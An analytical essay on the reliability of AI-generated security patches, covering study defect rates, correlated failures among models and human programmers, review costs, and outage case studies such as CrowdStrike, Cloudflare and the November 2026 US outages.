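In the 1Password study, 53.9% of the graded AI-generated patches left the flaw open, added a new one or did both. Another 20.1% closed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input, and 26.0% closed it cleanly. The researchers generated 6,480 patches, discarded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix, and graded the other 6,080. The 53.9% figure spread through the security press in August 2026, for example in CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*.

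All those patches addressed six flaws. The researchers chose flaws that needed changes in several files, functions or code paths, so the sample is weak evidence about ordinary ones. They also deliberately made some prompts wrong about the cause or the right fix. The share of clean patches rose to 31% with correct information and fell to 15% with wrong information. This shows the risk of giving a model an unchecked bug report. It also means that the 53.9% figure depends partly on the prompts.

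The grading was also unreliable. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a very hostile blog post, draws on the study's full paper and points out that the models under test did the grading. Their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail, 248 of 783 patches contained a counting mistake, and the graders caught it in 24 of those. The grading errors mostly made the models look better, so the true share of bad patches for these six flaws could be higher than 53.9%. The post accuses 1Password of publishing figures that its own researchers had shown to be wrong.

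*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) reached a similar number using a different method. Of 319 AI patches for 64 Java flaws, 24.8% were fully correct and 51.4% failed both the security test and the functional tests. The 51.4% figure comes from one hard benchmark and is a poor estimate of failure rates elsewhere. A repair pipeline also discards patches that fail its tests and tries again, so those failures cost a few dollars and never reach a customer. The share of passing patches that are wrong matters more to an operator, and Team Atlanta's 20% to 40% is a better guide to it.

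### How human fixes compare

Two older studies provide a base rate for errors in fixes written by people. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin and colleagues sampled fixes to bugs in released versions of four operating systems and judged 15% to 24% of them incorrect. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson studied more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects. About 7% did not completely fix the vulnerability, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way.

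These rates, especially Li and Paxson's, look better than the AI ones, but the comparison is biased in favour of people. The human fixes had already gone through whatever review the project did, and the studies could count only the mistakes that came to light. Experts searched the AI patches for faults before any reviewer had filtered out the bad ones. Human mistakes can stay hidden for years, as the one in plexus-utils did. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gives other examples, such as an incomplete fix to PyYAML, a Python library for reading data files, which later allowed attackers to run their own code.

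The Copy Fail case allows a small direct comparison between the Linux maintainers' work and AI patches. According to flyingpenguin, the maintainers' first fix contained the same counting mistake as the 248 AI patches, and the maintainers corrected it in their next change to the code.

Iranmanesh and colleagues provide a much larger comparison on the same flaws. They wrote 390 test attacks by hand, outside the repair process. The official human fixes blocked 324 of them and missed 66, spread over 40 of the 101 flaws. Combining their results for the two groups of attacks gives these approximate totals:

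| Fix | Share of the 390 attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Official human fix | 83% |
| AI, one pass | 66% |
| AI, with a second agent attacking each patch | 77% |

The figures depend on how many attacks of each type the researchers wrote, and they don't measure whether the fixes broke features. Still, a small model with an adversary came within about six points of the software's maintainers. It blocked 47 of the 66 attacks the maintainers missed but let through about 70 that they stopped.

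### What a thousand fixes a month would do

Even a low defect rate causes regular problems if there are enough fixes. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla found with Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model found for Firefox 148. Anthropic reports that one release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. In July, Microsoft told Windows customers to expect more fixes in each security release.

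Suppose a fraction *d* of released fixes are bad enough to cause widespread trouble. A release with *n* fixes then contains *n* × *d* bad ones on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. The table uses 0.5% and 0.1% for *d*. Both are guesses, set far below Li and Paxson's 5% because most of the damage they counted was probably minor.

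| Fixes in the release | Average number of bad fixes at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 (about the most an earlier Chrome version averaged) | 0.2 | 21% | 4% |
| 536 (average of Chrome 149 and 150) | 2.7 | 93% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 63% |

If 0.5% of fixes were bad, the share of Chrome versions with at least one bad fix would have risen from about one in five to nearly all.

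This by itself isn't a reason to patch more slowly. An update with ten times as many fixes carries ten times as many mistakes, but it also closes ten times as many flaws, so for an average update the balance between rushing and waiting stays about the same. But a company that used to get a bad update once or twice a year may now get one most months, and it needs a routine for handling them.

Large updates also make it harder to avoid one bad fix, because a customer who holds back the release goes without several hundred working fixes. Microsoft addresses this with Known Issue Rollback, which reverses one faulty change and leaves the rest of the update in place.

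Smaller, more frequent releases help too. If a vendor splits 1,000 monthly fixes into eight releases of 125, it still ships five bad fixes a month at the 0.5% rate, but each release has a slightly better than even chance of containing none. When a release breaks something, engineers have 125 fixes to check instead of 1,000.

### Who checks them all

The 0.5% rate depends on good checking. If 20% of plausible AI patches are wrong, about 200 of every 1,000 are wrong, and reviewers would have to catch all but four of those to get the rate down to 0.5%. They could let more through if most of the faults were harmless, but they can't know which are harmless without examining them.

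In *SoK*, researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to produce 53 plausible patches for $120 in model fees, then spent a person-week checking them by hand. At that pace, checking 1,000 patches a month would occupy roughly four or five experts full-time. Google can afford that, but many open-source projects cannot, and Kholoosi and colleagues found that a lack of security expertise and time was among the most persistent complaints in the field. The researchers also had an easier job than a maintainer would, because the patches were meant to fix planted flaws that the organisers had documented.

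Models could do some of the reviewing. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that automated code review will be necessary, preferably by a different tool from the one that wrote the code, with people focusing on the cases it flags. The 1Password study is a bad sign for this plan, because its graders missed the counting mistake in nine-tenths of the Copy Fail patches that had it. But they had been told to treat the maintainers' first fix, which contained the same mistake, as correct, so a model that knew the right answer might have done better.

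Running the patched program seems to be a more reliable check than reading the patch. Anthropic gave 1Password the same advice but added that experts should remain the final reviewers for now. Team Atlanta also found a cheap way to improve results. Having three agents each write a patch and letting a model choose among them usually gave more correct patches than any single agent.

When Iranmanesh and colleagues added a second, attacking agent, the average cost of a repair rose from $0.45 to $2.09. The AI patch then blocked every test attack that the official fix stops for 76 of the 101 flaws, up from 65. The system produced no acceptable patch for three of the other 25 flaws. For the remaining 22, its patches passed all its checks, including a human review, but left open at least one attack that the maintainers had closed.

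## What makes one bad fix fail everywhere at once?

Some bad fixes will get past every check. The harm they do depends heavily on whether they hit organisations one at a time or all together. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of a patch outage in any month. The average is ten outages a month whether the firms fail separately or all fail together in one month out of 100, as in the earlier example of 1,000 machines.

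Simultaneous outages do far more harm than the same number of independent ones because only so many people can help at once. Suppose technicians can restore 20 firms a day. If ten firms fail independently each month, each is running again within a day, so the downtime is at most ten firm-days a month. If 1,000 firms instead fail together once every 100 months, restoring them all takes 50 days and the average firm waits about 25, for a total of 25,000 firm-days. That averages 250 firm-days a month, at least 25 times as much downtime from the same number of failures.

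### The beta-factor model

Real outages are a mix of independent and shared failures. Reliability engineers measure the mix with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in an engineering software manual, gives the simplest version, in which a failure takes down either one component or the whole group. Shared failures matter most where safety depends on backups. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* credits the nuclear industry with leading the work on shared failures since the 1970s.

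At a beta of 10%, each firm's 1% monthly risk of failure splits into a 0.9% chance of failing alone and a 0.1% chance that every firm fails together. About nine of the 1,000 firms go down in an ordinary month, and all 1,000 go down about once in 83 years. With the same technicians, individual outages cause at most nine firm-days of downtime a month, while shared outages average 25 a month over the long run. Shared outages therefore account for a tenth of the failures but more than 70% of the downtime.

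Backups also lose most of their value. Suppose a firm runs a service on several systems, any one of which can keep it running, and each has a 1% chance of breaking when an update arrives. The table shows the chance that they all break.

| Systems | If failures are independent | If beta is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

The first backup cuts the risk by a factor of nine instead of 100. The second cuts it by only another 7%.

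The 10% is only an illustration. Engineers in safety-critical industries often estimate beta from a checklist about a system's design and operation, but any figure for patches would be a guess. The model is also rather crude, because a bad update hits only the firms that installed it before the vendor withdrew it, which could be 3% of firms or 90%.

### How one mistake reaches many machines

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the model to software in control systems. They attribute a shared failure to a common cause and a coupling mechanism. For a patch, the cause is the mistake in the fix, and the coupling mechanism is whatever carries it to many machines at once.

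The most obvious cause is that many organizations run identical software. Heavy reliance on one product is called a software monoculture, after a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. A fix that clashes with one hospital's unusual printer driver affects only that hospital, while a fix that crashes a standard installation of Windows affects organizations everywhere. Monoculture also makes testing easier, because a vendor can test one version much more thoroughly than ten. It probably leads to fewer bad fixes, but a larger share of them cause failures everywhere.

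Simultaneous release is the second coupling. If firms install the same update on different days, the early ones can warn the rest, but the warning comes too late when the fault takes time to show. The previous section mentioned an AI patch that stopped a program from releasing memory. If the program takes three weeks to run out of memory, every machine patched in that time has the fault before the first one crashes.

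A third coupling arises when one model writes many different fixes. The earlier estimate, that a release of 1,000 fixes has five bad ones on average and at least one 99.3% of the time, assumed independent mistakes. Suppose instead that the model misuses a particular memory function every time it appears, so that bad fixes come in batches of 50. The average is still five, but nine releases in ten are clean and one in ten has 50 faults scattered through the product, so reversing one change no longer repairs it.

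Models repeat mistakes, as they did with the counting error in the Copy Fail patches. If several vendors use the same model, the same mistake can appear across their products, and an attacker who notices it in one can look for it in the others.

The fourth coupling is between a fix and its tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write small Python programs, kept only those with faults that were hard to expose, and then had the same models write tests. Tests written in the same session as the faulty program caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone.

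The likely reason is that a model that can see the code assumes the code does what it should. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't close the gap. When told to check its own work, one model wrote almost twice as many tests but still caught fewer faults than it did from the description alone. According to *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

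Both results come from coding exercises much smaller than a real patch. They suggest that a test-writing agent should see the report of the flaw but not the proposed fix. Detection of these hard faults improved from 14% to 25% without any change of model, though three-quarters still went undetected.

The last coupling is between the machines being patched and the systems operators need to recover them. If an operator sends every rollback from one management server, and that server took the same bad update, it crashes with the rest of the fleet and staff have to visit the machines one by one. Much the same happens if the disk-encryption keys are on a server that is down, or if the machines crash before their network software starts.

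Shared systems can also spread an outage to organisations whose own machines are fine. During the 2017 WannaCry attack on England's National Health Service (NHS), some organisations lost access to records because they shared data or systems with an infected hospital trust. The health department doesn't know how many organisations this affected, according to Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* (2017).

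### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

If people working separately made unrelated mistakes, having two of them write or check each fix would remove most of the faults that one person would miss. Engineers have tried this approach since the 1970s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer.

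In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, 3,000 miles apart, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted version.

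Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs, and programs from both universities shared faults. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

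Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote its programs had worked casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In a UCLA experiment they cited, programmers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

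Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. UCLA had published no failure rates that could test it. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. A NASA-led group analysed 20 programs from four universities, written using methods similar to UCLA's, and again found that failures were not independent.

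This is one side's account of the dispute, but Knight and Leveson seem clearly right on the narrow statistical question. A detail from the UCLA experiment even supports them, since testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of which were identical.

The counts are tiny, but there is good reason to expect the pattern. Ordinary testing easily catches mistakes that only one person would make. The mistakes that survive tend to be ones that everybody makes, including testers. If so, better testing makes bad fixes rarer but raises the share that a second author would also have got wrong.

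Voting helped even though the programs' failures were not independent. In the 1986 experiment, three programs voting together failed on about 0.004% of inputs, against 0.07% for a single program. But nobody can assume the much larger gain that independent failures would give. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

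### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents running 23 models in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the original 200-test screen, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

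Most of the failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Different agents made the same mistake in all three languages.

Voting again reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and the worst had 419, so nearly all of them must have failed in the same way. Voting removed the individual mistakes, including those of one program that had failed more than 10,000 times, but not the shared mistake.

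A broader study of code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found less favourable results. The researchers had twelve models solve 224 contest problems, then let groups of five programs vote on the answers. Average reliability rose from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share was 24% when one model wrote all five programs. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and the best pairing of models did no better than the best single model. The researchers read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that those failing on different inputs often had the same underlying mistake.

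Voting among models cannot help on a problem that every model fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 63 hard programming problems to 18 models, and all 18 failed on five of them. With so few cases, the true share of such problems could be anywhere from 3% to 18%. Chen explains the result with a model much like the beta factor, in which every language model fails on some problems and each fails independently on the rest. Adding language models reduces only the independent failures.

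### Shared errors outside code

Most other measurements of shared errors come from question answering, not code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong agreed on the wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 of the models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

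Models that judge work by people or other models also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

Multiple-choice results may understate the risk that models fail together on patches, because writing a patch is much closer to writing an answer than to choosing one. Chen gave a set of models the same graduate-level science questions in both formats. There was no question that all the models got wrong when they could choose from answer options, but they all missed the same 10 of 79 questions when they had to write their own answers.

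It's unclear whether better models will fail together more or less often. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. But on the contest problems, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while the coding study counted failures on the same tests and left out the largest models.

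### Waiting has a correlated tail too

The WannaCry worm is still the clearest case of correlated damage from delayed patching. The attack began on May 12, 2017, and reached at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it affected at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts and infected 603 other health organisations, most of them doctors' practices.

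The health service had sent out critical alerts about the fix in March and April. Herald Scotland reported that every health organisation the worm hit was running unpatched or unsupported Windows, mostly Windows 7. In this case, monoculture harmed the organisations that had waited to patch. The worm stopped that evening only because a security researcher triggered its kill switch.

NotPetya, which followed on June 27, is a more complicated case. Its makers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine, and sent out the malware as an update. Any machine set to install M.E.Doc updates automatically was infected without anyone clicking anything, according to Malwarebytes' *All this EternalPetya stuff makes me WannaCry* (2017). The malware then spread to other machines through two Windows flaws that Microsoft had fixed in March, one of which WannaCry also used.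 Where that failed, it tried stolen passwords, as Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) explains. It reached large firms well outside Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk.

Slow patching helped NotPetya spread, but it got in through fast automatic updates, and it could still infect patched machines using stolen passwords. WannaCry is therefore much better evidence for patching quickly. Both worms used exploits that had already been leaked, so their makers didn't have to work them out from the patches. An attacker in 2026 may not need a leak, because a model can now turn some published fixes into exploits within an hour.

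As a rollout proceeds, a bad fix can hurt more machines, and a worm that relies on the old flaw can hurt fewer. When half the machines have the fix, neither can take down all of them. If an operator updates every machine at once, all of them go from being exposed to the worm to being exposed to any mistake in the fix.

### What diversity buys and what it costs

Using different models is the cheapest way to add diversity. Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, which mostly limited the technique to safety-critical systems (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). A second AI patch or review now costs a few dollars, but the benefit is also modest.

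Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether simple claims were true. In one version of the test, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and in another version of the test it was slightly higher.

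Their formula shows why. If two reviewers miss a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bad cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term depends only on how accurate the reviewers are. The table applies the formula to the 200 wrong patches that might be among 1,000 plausible AI fixes in a month. The miss rates are invented, and the correlations come from tasks that involved judging claims rather than code.

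| Second reviewer | Its miss rate | Correlation with the first | Wrong patches that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first reviewer misses 20%) | – | – | 40 |
| Same model family | 20% | 0.36 | 20 |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 16 |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 13 |
| Fully independent | 20% | 0 | 8 |

A second reviewer is well worth a few dollars, but halving its miss rate helps more than choosing it from another model family. Even two independent reviewers would let through about eight bad fixes, twice the four that the 0.5% defect rate allows.

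Running the patched program probably adds more protection than having a different model read it, because a run can expose a mistake that every model makes when it reads the code. A team can also run two separately written fixes on the same inputs and treat any difference in their outputs as an alarm. Safety engineers have long used this method. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs for its wing flaps and slats and disconnected the system if they disagreed for long enough. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red. Stopping the system when the versions disagree works only if stopping is safe, and the comparison misses any fault that both versions share.

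Software diversity is the only kind of diversity that also protects against a fault every reviewer missed. If a firm ran half of its 1,000 servers on a different operating system, a bad fix would take out 500 servers instead of all 1,000, though bad fixes would arrive about twice as often. The average number of servers down would stay the same, but the firm could probably keep working through each outage.

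An organization that splits its machines between two systems needs staff who know both, and it has to test everything twice. The split may also make theft easier, because if both halves hold the customer records, an intruder can attack whichever half has the worse flaw at the time. The two systems may share a library, as many products shared OpenSSL in 2014, and one bad fix to that library would then reach both.

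Few organisations could justify running a second, different version of every system in a fleet. It makes more sense for the handful of systems that staff need to repair the others, such as the management server, the login service and the backups. A second version of these is fairly cheap and keeps the rollback tools running when the rest of the fleet fails.

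## What happened when hurried updates failed?

Companies that cause large outages often publish detailed accounts of them, sometimes timed to the minute. Most of the best-documented cases involve virus definitions, settings or policy data, not patches. Vendors have long sent such material to every machine within minutes, so these cases show what can go wrong when patches are sent out just as fast.

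### CrowdStrike and McAfee

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, installs software called a sensor on each of a customer's computers. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can block malicious software before it starts. When an ordinary program crashes, the rest of the computer usually keeps running, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole machine.

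CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update that the company's sensor received in 2024. New sensor code went first to the company's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules, which tell the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for, went from the cloud to customers without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike classed the rules as configuration data, not code.

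The fault reached customers through CrowdStrike's careful release process, almost five months before the outage. On February 28, sensor version 7.11 added a way to watch named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 pieces of information for each rule to check, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists the checks that missed the mismatch, including 12 automated test cases, a stress test and several live releases of rules.

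At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released two new sets of rules, one of which checked the 21st value. A validator program approved it because the validator wrongly assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor read past the end of its list and crashed the machine. The rule and the validator relied on the same mistaken assumption, which can also happen with AI-written code and its tests.

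CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Machines that came online later were safe, but millions had already crashed. The sensor loads early in Windows startup, so many of these machines crashed again at every restart, before they could fetch the corrected file. Staff had to repair them by hand, according to the trade site Everything PR News. Ten days later, about 99% of sensors were back online.

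The new rules were not urgent. CrowdStrike wanted them to collect information about possible new attack techniques, and a few hours' delay would have done its customers almost no harm. Loading the file on a single Windows computer would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike now tests every new set of rules, sends it to a canary group first and lets customers choose when to receive it.

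Fourteen years earlier, the antivirus company McAfee had a very similar failure. On April 21, 2010, it released a file of virus definitions to counter an attack on Windows PCs, according to eWeek's *McAfee Offers to Reimburse Users Affected by Buggy Security Update*. The file caused McAfee's software to misidentify svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus and quarantine it. Computers then shut down or lost their network connection, according to an alert that a technician reposted the next day, *McAfee Update Causing Windows XP SP3 to Shut Down* (2010).

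The update crippled only computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. McAfee first said the problem affected less than half of one percent of its business accounts, then revised that statement (CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap*). The first figure looks low, because a Gartner analyst quoted by ITBusiness.ca estimated that half of business PCs ran that version. Technicians again had to repair the machines one at a time, and McAfee offered to send customers the fix on a CD.

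McAfee said a recent change to its test environment had let the bad file through. It promised to run later files through three separate rounds of testing, according to 404 Tech Support. On the site of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, one reader reported avoiding the outage by sending each new file to a small pilot group and then to the rest in tiers. A question on the same page was how large companies could test files in stages this way when new ones arrive daily or several times a day.

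### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. In the first week of December 2025, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of the web framework React. Cloudflare's firewall could block attacks on the flaw before they reached a customer's server, which is a mitigation rather than a patch. But the firewall held only the first 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, while applications built on Next.js, a framework that uses React, accept up to a megabyte by default. Cloudflare's engineers therefore began raising this limit to a megabyte, using a system that rolls out changes gradually (Cloudflare, 2025).

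During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a different system, which sends new settings to every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure and used a killswitch that had worked many times before, but nobody had ever used it on this type of rule. Servers running the older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request, skipped the rule and then tried to read its results. They found none and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for years.

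The setting went out at 08:47 UTC on December 5 and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts went off at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The 25-minute outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic.

The change that protected customers from the React flaw caused no reported problems. The outage came from a housekeeping change that could have waited until the afternoon. Urgent fixes tend to come with small changes like this, and an engineer who rolls out the fix in stages may not think to do the same for them.

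Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage 17 days earlier, on November 18. Cloudflare (2025) described it in a separate post as the company's worst since 2019. Engineers were gradually changing the permissions on a database that produced a file the company's bot detection uses to tell people from automated visitors. After the change, duplicate entries pushed the file past a fixed limit of 200 entries, and the proxy software that read it failed.

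Cloudflare rolled out the database change in stages, but every five minutes it sent a new file generated from the database to its entire network. While only part of the database had the change, some files were good and some were bad, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. This looked like an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

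An automated test caught the problem within three minutes of the first customer errors, but the engineers spent about two hours pursuing other explanations. They restored a good file at 14:30, three hours after the errors began, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Staging had made things worse by producing a confusing symptom, and it hadn't limited the damage.

Cloudflare was moving customers from its old proxy to a new one that year, so both were in use. In November the new proxy returned errors, while the old one kept serving pages but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that block bots turned real people away. In December one bad setting made the old proxy fail and took down 28% of the traffic. It might have taken down all of it if the new proxy had not kept working. Nobody had planned the overlap as a safeguard, but it is a good example of the software diversity discussed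 in the previous section.

After November, Cloudflare had promised to stop single updates from spreading everywhere at once. It had not finished that work by December 5.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025 is a useful comparison because it had nothing to do with security. Ventrata, a Google customer whose checkout page was failing that day, reproduces Google's full report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

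Every request to a Google Cloud service passes through a program that checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. On May 29, Google added new quota checks to this program and released them region by region. The release caused no problems at first because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, someone added such a policy with some blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so the program crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

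Google's engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had already built an off switch for the new code, and had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. One of the largest regions still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarted programs all sent requests to the same database at once and overloaded it.

Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began because its status page was also down. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too, so they had no warning.

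### The outages of November 2026

Over about a week in mid-November 2026, several large American organisations had serious outages. Microsoft's email service failed for almost a day. A router fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) disrupted aircraft communications and radar data, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that United Airlines lost some of its pilots' applications for half an hour and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its internal classified network. Apple, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had failures.

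Officials ruled out a cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said the likely reason for the outages was that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *Washington Sun* report in which three people said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same thing. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. Independent experts quoted in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) agreed.

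Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, was the most direct in blaming the recent banking glitches on patching in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His bank had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

This is the best evidence so far that a rush to patch can cause outages, but it is still weak. Moynihan should know what happened at his own bank, but he also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since customers will forgive a rush to protect their money more readily than carelessness. Neither the banks nor the NSA have published a timeline like Cloudflare's, so outsiders can't tell whether a patch was faulty, staff installed a good patch badly, or too many machines restarted at once. The *Sun*'s sources said the fixes temporarily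 overwhelmed the systems, which sounds more like a problem of volume than one bad patch.

Stanciuc reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 update, up from about 170 a year earlier. If 0.1% of fixes are defective, the lower of the two rates guessed earlier, the chance that the update contains at least one bad fix rises from 16% to 75%.

Officials said the outages were not connected, which may be right in the sense that no single bad update caused them. But AI models found flaws in everybody's software in the same months, so everybody was patching heavily at the same time. Failures can cluster when everybody's workload rises at once, even if the failures are independent.

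Suppose each of 50 large organisations has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any week. Four or more will fail in the same week about once in 12 years. If heavy patching raises each one's chance to 5%, this will happen about one week in four. Such a cluster is less harmful than a failure like CrowdStrike's, because the organisations fail in different ways and each can fix its own problem. Since the failures have different causes, staging any one patch more carefully would not prevent the cluster.

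Microsoft's outage, the only one of these with a full public report, doesn't fit the pattern of rushed patching. In July, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that connect users to its email service, and the update contained a fault that made the servers lock up under heavy load. The update passed its load tests because the test machines had fewer processor cores, which makes the fault milder. It then ran worldwide for more than three months (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

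On November 12, three ordinary conditions coincided. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which Microsoft (2026) attributed in its final report to planned maintenance. Traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, had moved to the same gateway, and North America was at its daily peak. Servers began to lock up, and each failure pushed traffic onto the next server. Within two hours, the share of unresponsive servers peaked at more than 80%.

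The faulty update was months old and Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not reverse it quickly, so engineers wrote a new update that restored the old behaviour. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report by the consultancy 365Fanatic.

### Has an AI-written fix caused a large outage?

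Nobody has publicly traced a large outage to a security fix that an AI system wrote. In the November cases, AI models found the flaws, but none of the officials or executives said that models had written or installed the fixes. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Fortune that a model may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break, and that the person approving the patch sees only a recommendation. His account is plausible, but he gave no example from the banks or the NSA.

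Outages from other kinds of AI-written code are apparently common. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had one. The figure covers AI code in general, and an "outage" can be anything from a broken page on one website to a day without email, so it is weak evidence about security fixes.

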